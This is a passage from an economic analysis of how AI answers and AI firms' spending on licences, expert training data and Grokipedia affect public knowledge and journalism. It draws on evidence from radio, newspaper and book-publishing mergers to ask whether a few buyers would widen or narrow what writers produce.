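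That result assumes that investigating is equally hard for everyone. If it isn't, the people who find it hardest gain from the AI. Easy checking helps even more. In Le's example, people who can check an answer with effort worth 5 percent of its value, and who investigate only when it is wrong, get on average 93 percent of the value of a right answer instead of 70 percent. Click counts therefore understate the value of a source that users can easily open and check.

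### How sharply people cut their effort

Nobody has shown that the elasticity of effort exceeds four in any field. Kallel and El Louadi say the model depends on this unmeasured value, and they expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, and many people learn out of curiosity. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, giving compulsory medical training as an example of something that would make effort less elastic. AI could still reduce what these professions know, but it would be less likely to make their knowledge collapse.

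*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment with short tasks such as adding numbers and summarising paragraphs, found that AI assistance significantly reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks. This supports the assumption that people do less when AI helps. But the experiment did not measure how sharply effort responds to reward, and tasks such as adding seven numbers do not contribute to public knowledge.

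Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing how much people contribute in public across teams or places that adopted AI assistants at different times. They acknowledge that this would not directly measure the quantity in the model. People might use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the answers, or go on reasoning in private chats and company wikis. An AI firm with access to a private chat may still learn from a fix in it, but other engineers and rival firms cannot read it.

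In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the first model are identical and each live for one period, so generations never overlap. Real societies have experienced people whose main work is to preserve and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help in raising children may explain why humans live so long past childbearing age. They don't teach to solve their own problems, so AI advice does not remove their reason to teach. In the equations, they would add knowledge however little effort everyone else makes, as the synthetic data does.

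Robbins is right that even a small group of this kind would keep the stock of public knowledge above zero. But a small enough group might keep it only slightly above zero. People in the group also need an income. Reporters and researchers are among the clearest examples, and AI answers threaten the money that pays reporters on the open web.

### Paying for what people neglect

If people add too little to public knowledge because nobody pays them for it, one remedy could be to pay them. Neither Acemoglu and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues model an AI firm that commissions reporting, so the effects described here are inferences from their equations.

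In the first model, commissioned reporting would play the same role as synthetic data or Robbins's grandmothers, and enough of it could prevent the collapse. An AI firm would have a reason to pay for it, because the firm's advice is worthless to customers who lack the general knowledge to use it. A single dominant firm would have a stronger reason than one of five competitors, because less of the benefit would go to rivals' customers. Concentration might therefore make it more likely that the collapse is prevented, but one company would choose the subjects.

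The equations leave out the choice of what to research because they treat general knowledge as a single quantity that any research increases. A real funder has to choose between subjects such as water, schools and the courts. If each subject had its own stock of knowledge, the funder could maintain the ones its customers ask about while the others declined. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets already reward predictions about particular people and cases far better than they reward checking and replication. He wants public and community institutions to pay for verification, which would at least let more than one kind of funder choose the subjects.

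In the collaboration game, the effect of funding depends on what the funder pays for. In the high-incentive task with m = 2, if a funder pays 0.375 to each person who works by hand, the share of people using AI falls from a half to an eighth. The average payoff, not counting the payment, rises from 2.25 to 2.53, slightly above the 2.5 people had without AI.

Paying only for better training text could leave people worse off than doing nothing. In this game, partly reducing model collapse can do harm because more people stop working by hand. Suppose that commissioned articles halve the strength of model collapse, from m = 2 to m = 1. AI is then just good enough for everyone to use it, and the average payoff falls to 2. People do better than they did without AI only if m drops below 0.5.

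Le's equations give a rough estimate of how much commissioning might be necessary. If 5 percent of facts change between AI releases, keeping the AI 70 percent accurate requires about 12 percent of new text to come from people who found things out themselves, and keeping it 90 percent accurate requires about 47 percent. The calculation assumes that text copied from AI stays accurate until the facts change, so the real shares could be higher.

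A dominant buyer might also spend too little on the work that adds most. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI firm that pays creators for their effort. Raising its rate means paying more for all of a creator's work, so the firm stops raising it too early. Creators whose work shares nothing with the general trend make about half the effort that would be best for society. In a large market of similar creators, they make about 79 percent of it, because extra effort there would have added less. Original creators may still earn more than imitators, but the shortfall in effort is greatest among the people who do not share the common errors and are most able to expose them. Dai and colleagues also find that buying new human work may not protect a model if the writers rely heavily on AI, because their work becomes more alike.

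Paying creators for training data can keep them working even as they lose their audience. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside an AI trained on both. Without payment for training, the platform has to protect the weaker creator's sales, or she would leave and take her work with her. If the platform must pay for training, she stays even when nobody buys from her directly, so the platform raises the price of creators' work and lets the AI take all her customers. She still earns more than she would without the payment. A local newspaper could likewise use an AI firm's money to keep its reporters but lose the residents who used to write in to correct its mistakes.

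## What AI firms pay for, and who can read it

AI firms spend billions of dollars a year on human work, mostly for training exercises that nobody outside the firms and their suppliers will read. They pay publishers much less, mainly for articles the publishers would have produced anyway. The second link in the forecast is that a few AI firms become the main buyers of new reporting and research. That shift has therefore gone much further in the market for training exercises than in journalism.

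### Licences for existing work

The best-known licence is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Meta has since agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, as Tobitt reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026).

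These sums are small compared with a large publisher's revenue, but a licence costs almost nothing to fulfil, so nearly all the money is profit. Rob Kelly, who once ran a licensing business for a magazine company and now tracks AI deals, thinks $50 million a year could be more than most of News Corp's publications earn. A publisher could therefore come to depend on an AI firm that supplies only a small share of its revenue.

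Lawsuits have led to some of the deals. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Publishers have brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023, and Tobitt counts about six against Perplexity, an AI search company. *The New York Times*, which led the claims against OpenAI, already had a $100 million deal with Google. Kelly thinks the paper sued quickly because it knew what its articles were worth.

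Very few publishers have a deal with an AI firm. Nielsen wrote in July 2026 that AI firms and publishers had signed about 50 agreements, while the trade body WAN-IFRA alone brings together more than 3,000 news publishing companies. That puts the share of major and medium-size publishers with a deal below 2 percent. Kelly has logged 99 deals, but his list includes companies such as the review site Yelp. Even if all 99 were with different news publishers, they would cover about 3 percent of 3,000. Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market* describes a few large deals at the top, a middle layer of licensing marketplaces, and an unpaid majority of publishers and creators.

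That majority may have to wait a long time. In October, Pachal (2026) wrote in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the big agreements seemed to be slowing. One publishing executive had told a meeting in London that talks with AI companies had almost stopped. Nielsen can imagine a few much bigger deals making AI firms major customers of the news agencies. AFP, the Associated Press and Reuters each have at least one deal already, and Reuters publishes more than two million text stories a year. The bigger deals would pay for a lot of original reporting, but they would do little for the small publishers that have lost most of their search traffic.

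### Why training rights are fading from deals

In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals let the AI firm train on the publisher's work. By September 2026 Kelly judged that only 40 to 50 percent of deals emphasised training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. But spending is shifting toward retrieval, in which an AI product looks up articles while it answers a question.

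One likely reason is that an archive is close to a one-off purchase. Once an AI firm has trained on 20 years of a newspaper, another year adds only about 5 percent to the text. An answer about this morning's election result needs this morning's article, so a publisher can keep charging for retrieval. Retrieval is also easier to measure, because a product can log the pages it opens, while tracing a sentence from a trained model back to the articles that influenced it is very hard.

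AI firms also have weak incentives to pay for training text. They argue that the law already lets them use most public pages, and Nielsen expects the courts to take years to decide. Kelly thinks models have not run out of material, because people record more of the world every year. Dzieza and Field (2025) say in *Feeding the machine* that most of the recent improvement in models has come from smaller sets of material that experts write to order. A developer who wants a better model may gain more by hiring lawyers to write exercises than by buying another newspaper's archive.

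Companies that sell content also ask for ways to reach customers inside AI answers. Under Yelp's deal with OpenAI, someone looking for a plumber can request a quote through a button in the AI answer. Kelly expects *The New York Times* to settle with OpenAI on similar terms that would let it sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside answers.

If a deal covers retrieval but not training, the fees could fund a newspaper for years while later models learn nothing from its reporting.

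### Payment by the answer

Google has avoided the lump-sum deals that OpenAI and others have signed. Its AI contribution pilot instead pays websites when their pages contribute significantly to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Google was paying roughly 100 publishers by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

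Google's payments to about 100 publishers for AI answers vary widely. One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, a later entrant has collected $50,000 to $60,000 so far, and several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. The payments equal about 0.1% of advertising revenue at several small and midsize sites, as Rijo pointed out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (2026). Schwartz's *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (2026) applied that figure to the publishers as a whole. Even if all 100 earned $1 million a year, Google would be paying only $100 million annually.

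According to the help document that Schwartz quotes, Google pays for a page only if it influences the answer while the AI is generating it, not if Google uses it afterwards to confirm a fact. A newspaper that confirms another's findings may therefore go unpaid, as it would if AI firms set prices by novelty.

Publishers in the pilot see a monthly total but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Some use the payments to learn what content is valuable to Google's AI, so they can produce more of it. A scheme that pays for existing pages may thus influence what publishers write next. Sites on niche subjects with loyal readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more, which gives some support to Prince's prediction that AI firms will pay most for material their models lack. Several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer.

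Google now pays, but so little that publishers would hardly benefit if OpenAI and Anthropic followed its lead, as they told Prince they would.

Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, also has a usage-based deal with Amazon for its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Data brokers such as Exa copy web pages and sell access to AI developers. Pachal reports that Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. At that price, an article that cost $500 to produce would have to be delivered 500,000 times to cover its cost, even if the broker passed all the revenue to the publisher.

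Pay-per-use schemes also depend on how the buyer defines use. Pachal cites an AirOps study of more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. Some of the other pages may still have influenced the answers. Another study he cites found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on a topic but rarely credits it.

### Expert work bought through contractors

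AI firms spend far more on material they order for post-training. Dzieza and Field put the total at over $10 billion in 2025 and say about five companies paid the vast majority of it. They warn that there are no good statistics and that the figure comes from rough estimates by investors and industry insiders.

In a typical purchase, a data contractor might hire a lawyer to write a legal problem and a list of what a good answer must contain. The AI firm's model attempts the problem many times, and training makes it more likely to give answers that score well against the list. Other experts compare two answers and choose the better one. According to The Information, contractors also build imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, in which AI agents can practise office work.

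Mercor, one of the largest contractors, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent on a year earlier, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. About 91 percent of the first-half revenue came from companies that develop general-purpose models, and Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, which would be roughly $410 million for the six months.

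In 2024, its competitor Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Another competitor, Scale AI, had about $870 million, according to *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in November that investors had valued the company at $20 billion. Foody writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, though far fewer probably work at any one time. In 2025 it had tens of thousands of contractors, paid up to $200 an hour, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

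For most of these people, the work supplements another income. Oxford Economics' *the economic impact of the data annotation industry* includes a survey of about 900 American annotators, of whom 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 percent said extra earnings had attracted them. But some contractors are beginning to look more like employers. Handshake AI has about 800 experts working full time, according to Huxiu, more than many newsrooms have.

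Some of what these experts write has never been on the open web. Established companies do not want to give AI firms the information needed to automate their business, so Mercor hires their former employees, who know how the work is done. This adds to the stock of written knowledge, but only the AI firm and its contractor can read it.

The number of buyers may grow. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Huxiu puts the core Chinese budget for advanced data at no more than about two billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, so either the estimates cover different purchases or at least one is wrong. Mercor also expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as other companies start adapting models to their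 own work. Mercor made that projection for investors, and because it depends on a few customers, it has good reason to tell them that this will soon change.

At some AI firms, individual teams or researchers decide what to buy and sign their own contracts, while OpenAI has a central data team.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's Grokipedia is an online encyclopaedia written largely by Grok, the model made by his company xAI. It launched in late 2025 and has 5.9 million pages in its site map. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reports that xAI began with a copy of Wikipedia, and Grok then generated more details and articles. Much of the underlying human work came from Wikipedia's unpaid volunteers, which is very different from Prince's picture of an AI firm paying for reporters.

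Readers can only suggest edits to Grokipedia, which Grok then accepts or rejects. In April 2026 the reviews stopped without announcement. Investigators from the legal publication Lawfare tested the system by suggesting an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. They found, as quoted in Techdirt, that other users had already suggested the same update, some the day after the sale, and that all the requests were still "in review". *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 13,000 edits were waiting by August and that people and AI services were still taking information from the site.

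Grok started reviewing articles again around the end of September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. Монахова reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that the checked pages included those on Barack Obama and Musk. A fault or decision at one company had stopped corrections to millions of articles for about five months. On Wikipedia, a volunteer who notices a mistake can usually fix it at once.

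In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also gives Grokipedia some credit. After reading its articles about himself, he concluded that AI is good at finding small details in obscure parts of the internet. An AI encyclopaedia could therefore cover subjects that volunteers have neglected, if somebody has already published something about them.

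### What outsiders can read and correct

An AI firm's purchases differ in how much of the material other people can see.

| What the AI firm pays for | Who can read it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's articles | The publisher's readers, sometimes only subscribers | Readers, people in the story and other newsrooms can challenge it |
| Expert-written exercises and ratings | The AI firm and its contractor | The AI firm and its contractor |
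| Grokipedia | Anyone | Readers can suggest edits, but Grok decides |

The articles that AI firms license are published, although the contracts are usually secret. If *The Wall Street Journal* makes a mistake in an article that OpenAI has paid to use, a reader or a rival newspaper can still point it out.

Outside readers don't see the exercises that experts write to train AI models. Suppose a tax lawyer misreads a new rule and writes the mistake into an exercise. A model trained on it may then give the wrong advice to thousands of people. Another lawyer could notice the bad advice, but could not see where it came from or find other exercises with the same mistake. If the first lawyer had published the explanation in a trade magazine, colleagues could have checked it and either learned from it or corrected it.

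AI firms check what they buy. They can train one version of a model with a batch of exercises and another without it, then compare the scores. According to a Huxiu article, Chinese developers have used such tests to identify and blacklist bad suppliers. The article describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, until the people doing the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Only 5 percent of the delivery was careful work, and the rest was padding. But the scores measure only whether a batch helped on the firm's chosen tests, so the firm may not notice that one exercise misstates a tax rule.

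Public data can have flaws too, but more people can find them. SWE-bench Verified was a public set of programming problems that developers used to compare models. OpenAI stopped using it after examining 138 problems and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Because the problems were public, people outside OpenAI could also look for flaws, and anyone who had relied on the scores could reconsider them. Outsiders can't check a private set for similar flaws or learn which results to doubt.

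AI firms have commercial reasons for this secrecy, because the exercises reveal what a firm is trying to teach its next model. Hackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor in 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote that Mercor lost a customer because of the breach. Huxiu also reports industry talk that AI firms buy data outright to keep it from rivals.

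### Why firms may pay for secret work and not public work

In this illustrative example, an article costs 100 to produce. If it is published, it is worth 40 to each of five AI firms, because all of them can use it to improve their answers. If one firm keeps it exclusive, it is worth 120 to that firm, because some of its rivals' customers will switch.

| Who pays, and for what | Value to the funder | Cost | Funder's gain |
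|---|---|---|---|
| One of five firms, for a public article | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| One of five firms, for an exclusive article | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| A single dominant firm, for a public article | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The public article is worth 200 to the five firms together, twice what it costs, but none of them will pay for it alone. One firm will pay for the exclusive version, which no one else can read. Three firms could share the cost of a public article and each gain about 7. But each would gain more by being one of the two firms that read it for free, which gain 40, or by buying an exclusive, which would gain it 20.

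If one firm served all five firms' customers, it would fund the public article because it would have no rivals to withhold the article from. But that firm alone would choose the subjects.

The result changes if readers still pay for most of the work. Suppose subscriptions and advertising cover 70 of the article's cost. One AI firm would then gain 10 by paying the remaining 30, even if its four rivals used the article for free. A licence can top up a newspaper's income from other customers in this way. If that other income falls below 60, the gap exceeds the 40 that the article is worth to each firm, and no single firm will fill it. The loss of readers in the first link of the forecast therefore also makes it harder for AI firms' payments to sustain public reporting.

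AI firms can also keep a training exercise exclusive more easily than a news story. Users never see the exercise, only a model that has become better at a subject such as tax law. But a chatbot has to tell users an exclusive story for it to be useful, and rivals can then repeat the facts. This may be why AI firms spend billions on private exercises and show little interest in hiring reporters. Prince's example of an exclusive interview assumes that a week's head start would be worth paying for, which may be true of an interview with Taylor Swift but is less likely for a report on a council's budget.

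### How far AI firms are from paying for most new content

AI firms are far from being able to pay for most of the world's research. Governments, companies and universities worldwide spend more than $2 trillion a year on research and development, so the $10 billion that AI firms spent on expert data in 2025 was less than half a percent of that. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026. If they spent all of it on research, it would cover about 5 percent of the world's total. AI firms could still dominate particular fields, as they already do in research on large language models.

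The comparison is rougher for journalism, because nobody has a reliable world total for what reporting costs. Newspapers worldwide take in about $100 billion a year. If a fifth of that pays for journalism, which is only an assumption, their reporting costs $20 billion a year. That figure excludes broadcasters and magazines.

If all of the about 50 deals in Nielsen's count paid $50 million a year, as OpenAI's deal with News Corp does, AI firms would be paying $2.5 billion a year. Adding $100 million for Google's pilot gives a generous upper estimate of $2.6 billion, or 13 percent of the assumed cost of newspaper journalism. Most publishers with deals are much smaller than News Corp, so the true share is probably a few percent at most. Nearly all of this money buys the use of articles that publishers chose to produce, and AI firms probably commission well below 1 percent of new journalism.

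AI firms could afford much more. Half of the assumed $20 billion is $10 billion, about what AI firms spent on expert data in 2025 and less than a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. A whole news agency would cost far less. The French state gave AFP €120 million in 2025, about a third of AFP's revenue. The London Stock Exchange Group pays Reuters News $325 million a year, around half of Reuters News's revenue, which suggests that an agency of that size costs about $650 million a year to run, or 0.6 percent of the two AI firms' combined revenue.

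AI firms spend freely on talent, data and energy but have not made bigger deals for news, so Nielsen infers that they do not believe exclusive news would give them an edge over rivals. He also expects them to hesitate before buying or building newsrooms, because doing so would draw attention from politicians and regulators and make the firms legally liable for what the newsrooms published. Google considered such a move almost 20 years ago and decided against it. An AI firm that changed its mind would already have the money to start quickly.

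## Do a few buyers pay for more variety or less?

The third link in the forecast is that a few buyers would narrow what writers produce. AI firms commission too little journalism for anyone to measure this effect yet, so the best evidence comes from older media in which a few companies came to own or buy most of the output. Some of this evidence suggests that variety can increase instead, because a company that owns several similar outlets has a reason to make them different.

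### Why one owner might offer more

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner argued that competing radio stations crowd into the most popular programmes, because a share of a large audience can be worth more than all of a small one. Suppose a town has 1,000 listeners, of whom 700 want pop, 200 want country and 100 want jazz. With five separately owned stations, four would play pop to 175 people each and one would play country to 200. None would switch to jazz for an audience of 100. But a company that owned all five would gain nothing from splitting the pop audience, so it could play pop on one station, country on a second and jazz on a third. The town would then have three kinds of music instead of two.

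The other two stations would then add nothing, so the company might close them. It might not offer jazz either, because if jazz fans will listen to pop when there is nothing better, the company already has them as listeners. As George (2001) recounts in *What's Fit To Print*, another economist, Jack Beebe, pointed out in 1977 that a single owner would remove duplicates but have no incentive to replace them with anything new.

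Berry and Waldfogel, in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), show with a simple model how a merger can help or harm listeners. Radio formats lie on a line from 0 to 1, and listeners' tastes spread evenly along it. Each person listens to the nearest station for a share of the day equal to

1 − t × distance

where t measures how much people mind a station that doesn't quite suit them. A station's profit is its total listening minus a fixed cost, F.

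In the first example, t is 1, F is 0.3, and two rival stations both sit at 1/2. The average listener is 1/4 away and listens for 75 percent of the day. Each station gets half of that, 0.375, and makes a profit of 0.075. Neither can gain by moving alone. If one moved to 1/4, it would suit people on the left better but lose many in the middle. Its profit would fall to about 0.036 and its rival's would rise to 0.192.

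If the two stations merge, their owner no longer risks losing the middle to a rival, so it moves them to 1/4 and 3/4. This halves the average distance between listeners and their nearest station. Each station's listening rises to 0.4375 and its profit to 0.1375.

In the second example, people are choosier (t is 4) and stations are cheaper to run (F is 0.2). Three separate owners settle at 1/5, 1/2 and 4/5. A company that owns all three does best by closing one and moving the others to 1/4 and 3/4. It loses some listening but saves the cost of a station. A newcomer at 1/2 would attract listening of only 0.1875, less than its cost of 0.2, so no one opens a station there.

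| Listeners | Owners | Stations' positions | Share of the day people listen | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Two | 1/2 and 1/2 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Tolerant | One | 1/4 and 3/4 | 87.5% | 0.275 |
| Choosy | Three | 1/5, 1/2 and 4/5 | 66% | 0.06 |
| Choosy | One | 1/4 and 3/4 | 50% | 0.10 |

Both mergers raise profits, but only the first gives people more of what they want to hear. Berry and Waldfogel add a case in which F is 0.17, so a newcomer could make money at 1/2. The owner then moves its two stations inward, to 0.29 and 0.71, so that the gap between them is too small for a newcomer to make money. People at the edges are then farther from the nearest station.

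### American radio after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let one company own up to eight stations in the largest local radio markets, where the limit had been about four. Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. The average index rose from 1,272 to 2,096, roughly what would happen if a market went from eight companies of equal size to five.

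Because the law allowed more consolidation in larger markets, the researchers could compare markets where ownership changed a lot with markets where it changed little. On average, markets with fewer than 15 stations lost 0.3 owners and gained 3.9 stations and 2.7 formats, while those with more than 30 stations lost nine owners and gained 1.2 stations and 4.2 formats. Consolidation therefore seems to have discouraged new stations while increasing the number of formats per station.

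The evidence that it increased the total number of formats is weaker. The effect disappeared in several of the researchers' checks and reversed in one. Formats are also an imperfect measure of variety, because stations with different formats can play many of the same songs. Of the 30 songs that rock stations played most, 14 were also in the top 30 on alternative stations. Companies also often chose similar formats for their stations in the same market. About 28 percent of station pairs with the same owner in the same market had similar but not identical formats, compared with 18 percent of all pairs. This is consistent with owners trying to leave no gap for a newcomer, although sharing staff and advertisers could also explain it.

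Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, avoided much of the problem with labels by looking at what 1,094 stations played between 1998 and 2001. When two stations with the same format in the same city came under one owner, their playlists became less alike. The share of each playlist given to artists the other station never played rose by 7 percentage points. But the stations also seem to have become more like their remaining competitors, so the total number of artists on the air did not rise. The merged stations gained listeners, and their competitors lost about as many. Variety increased only where one company came to own every station Sweeting tracked in a format, and there it rose by 7 percent.

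Steiner's argument therefore seems to hold only when there is close to a single owner. When rivals remained, the merged companies mostly took listeners from them instead of reaching people nobody served. Prince expects about five AI firms, which is closer to the case where Sweeting found no gain.

### More topics in newspapers, fewer sides

George's study gives the best support for the idea that concentration widens coverage. It uses a directory that sorted reporters and editors at about 1,500 American daily newspapers into roughly 150 subjects, such as travel, banking and religion. George compared 207 local markets in 1993 and 1999. For each owner a market lost, it gained about four subjects, even though it lost about 0.7 newspapers. The remaining papers also became less alike in how they divided their staff among subjects.

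Some of the new subjects may only have been narrower job titles. When George combined the 150 subjects into about 50 broader ones, the gain fell from four to one. The gain was also concentrated in big cities. The number of subjects rose 46 percent in the largest fifth of markets but fell by between 4 and 10 percent in the smallest three-fifths. This pattern fits the theory, because the largest markets also lost the most owners, but other changes in big cities could have contributed.

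George counted the subjects newspapers covered, not the positions they took. The European Journalism Observatory objected that the published 2007 version of the study does not address diversity of opinion, especially where an owner's interests are at stake. By George's count, a market could gain variety by adding a food critic and a property editor even if it lost the only newspaper that opposed the mayor.

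In 1924, most American newspapers had ties to the Republican or Democratic party and hundreds of cities had more than one paper, so data from that year can be used to study the political positions papers take. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) uses this data to fit a model of how papers entered a town, chose a party and set prices, then reruns the model under different rules.

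| Arrangement in the model | Towns with two or more papers | Towns with papers from both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Separate owners, as in 1924 | 256 | 143 |
| One owner for all papers in a town | 126 | 62 |
| Separate newsrooms that set prices together | 415 | 238 |
| The subsidy per copy that gives the largest economic benefit | 1,253 | 704 |

Putting every paper in a town under one owner cuts the number of towns where both parties have a paper by more than half. Most of the loss comes from having fewer papers. When an owner still runs two papers, they are only slightly less likely to support different parties than if they had separate owners. This last result depends partly on assuming that papers with the same owner share any cost advantage in backing one party, which pushes them toward the same side.

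Competition also affects which party a newspaper supports. If every paper had chosen its party as though it had no competitors, the number of towns with both parties would have fallen from 143 to 68, with no change in the number of papers. Competition therefore increased variety, contrary to Steiner's prediction, and advertising helps explain why. In the radio model, advertisers pay the same for every listener. In 1924, according to Gentzkow and colleagues, a newspaper earned about $13.47 a year in advertising from a reader who took no other paper, but $7.44 from one who did. Papers from the same party shared more readers, so a paper could earn more by supporting the other party.

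Rival AI firms might come to favor different viewpoints for a similar reason. If conservatives prefer a conservative chatbot and liberals a liberal one, a firm can win customers by taking the side its rivals have neglected, as Prince predicts. That would preserve some viewpoint diversity, but only while there are several firms.

Mergers can also change a newspaper's quality. Fan (2013), in *Ownership Consolidation and Product Characteristics*, modelled American dailies and simulated a merger in Minneapolis. The predicted effects differed substantially depending on whether the papers could change only their prices or also their content. A regulator who checks only what readers pay, or what AI firms pay writers, could therefore misjudge a merger.

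LHeude found that consolidation explains about a third of the decline in American newspapers' coverage of local politics. The rest comes from changes in readers' demand for print and in their interest in local subjects. In a simulation where Gannett, the largest newspaper chain, buys every remaining independent paper, local news falls by 4 percent. This modest loss suggests that local reporting depends more on whether somebody will pay for it than on who owns the paper.

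### When a few publishers buy most of the big books

Radio and newspaper mergers mainly show what owners offer an audience. An American court has examined how a few large book publishers buy new writing, which is closer to what AI firms would do as patrons.

In *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped Penguin Random House, the largest book publisher in the United States, from buying Simon & Schuster, the third largest. The government's case concerned monopsony, in which a buyer is powerful enough to push down the prices it pays. The court focused on books that publishers expect to sell well, which it identified by an advance (money the author receives before the book earns royalties) of at least $250,000. These books account for 70 percent of all the advances publishers pay, according to The Bookseller.

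The merged company would have bought 49 percent of these books. The Herfindahl index of market concentration would have risen by 891 to 3,111. Official guidelines presumed harm if a merger raised the index by more than 200 to a level above 2,500. Competing bids can raise what an author is paid. In one auction, four publishers opened with bids between $150,000 and $400,000, and the book sold for $775,000 after six rounds. When Simon & Schuster won a book, Penguin Random House was the runner-up about 60 percent of the time. Legal Dive reports an estimate that the merger would have cut advances by 4 percent for top-selling authors who negotiated with Penguin Random House.

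Less famous authors have more choice of publisher. Justice Department slides from the trial show that publishers outside the five largest signed only 9 percent of the contracts for expected top sellers but 45 percent of those for other books. In journalism, AI firms could similarly end up paying for most investigations that take a year and a team of lawyers, while small outlets and newsletters keep buying or producing cheaper work. The court also found that self-publishing is a poor substitute for a large publisher, partly because authors cannot pay themselves an advance. A reporter with a newsletter has the same problem funding a story that takes a year.

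Counting each brand as a separate buyer would have exaggerated the number of buyers. Penguin Random House had almost 100 imprints, editorial groups with their own names and specialities, and it let some of them bid against one another. But the court found that the imprints often coordinated their bids and sometimes agreed to offer the same amount, which would be illegal between independent companies. Authors still had several editors who might like their book. Reporters might likewise have a choice of editors at an AI firm with separate newsrooms, though the same firm would pay them all.

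The ruling is weaker evidence on variety. The government argued that the merger would reduce the number of books as well as authors' advances (Fortune, 2022), but the court had to judge only whether the merger was likely to reduce competition substantially. Simon & Schuster's owner then declined to extend the merger agreement to wait for an appeal (Hershberger and Cader, 2022). The merger never happened, so nobody can check how it would have affected the range of books.

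### Would filling the gaps widen what people write?

Prince's Swiss cheese argument is that AI firms would pay most for work that fills gaps in their models' knowledge. Like the owner of Steiner's five stations, a buyer who followed this rule would avoid paying twice for the same thing.

The earlier numbers can also describe AI firms. Suppose 700 people choose an AI service for its national politics coverage, 200 for medicine and 100 for local councils, and five firms each employ one reporter.

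| | Five competing AI firms | One AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | 2 | 3 |
| Separate accounts of national politics | 4 | 1 |
| Reporters employed | 5 | 3 |

The single firm fills the gap on local councils but eliminates three of the four accounts of national politics and two of the jobs. Prince's hopes therefore partly conflict. He wants many AI firms to compete, and he warned O'Reilly that "massive centralization" could replace the decentralising power of the web. He also wants those firms to fill gaps in coverage, but in this example competing firms leave the gap on local councils open.

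Competition could still fill the gap if firms became better at finding neglected customers. Radio companies that merged while they still had rivals mostly did not do this, but they had only a few stations to place. An AI service can add a subject, such as local councils, without giving up politics or medicine. A firm would cover councils whenever the extra customers brought in more than the reporter's salary. The variety of topics is therefore more likely to grow under AI firms than it was in radio.

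The variety a firm pays for depends largely on how it finds the gaps. The District Court found that book publishers' sales estimates are reasonably reliable, but only 35 in 100 books make a profit, and some best sellers, such as Stephen King's *Carrie*, were unexpected. Publishers manage the remaining uncertainty by buying widely, which gives unusual books a chance. An AI firm that pays only for answers to questions its users already ask would take fewer such risks.

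The radio evidence may also understate the risk of closures. None of the stations Sweeting studied closed between 1998 and 2001, largely because broadcasting licences were scarce and valuable. An AI firm would not lose a licence by shutting a news bureau. In this respect it would be more like the newspaper owners in George's study, who often closed a paper after a merger.

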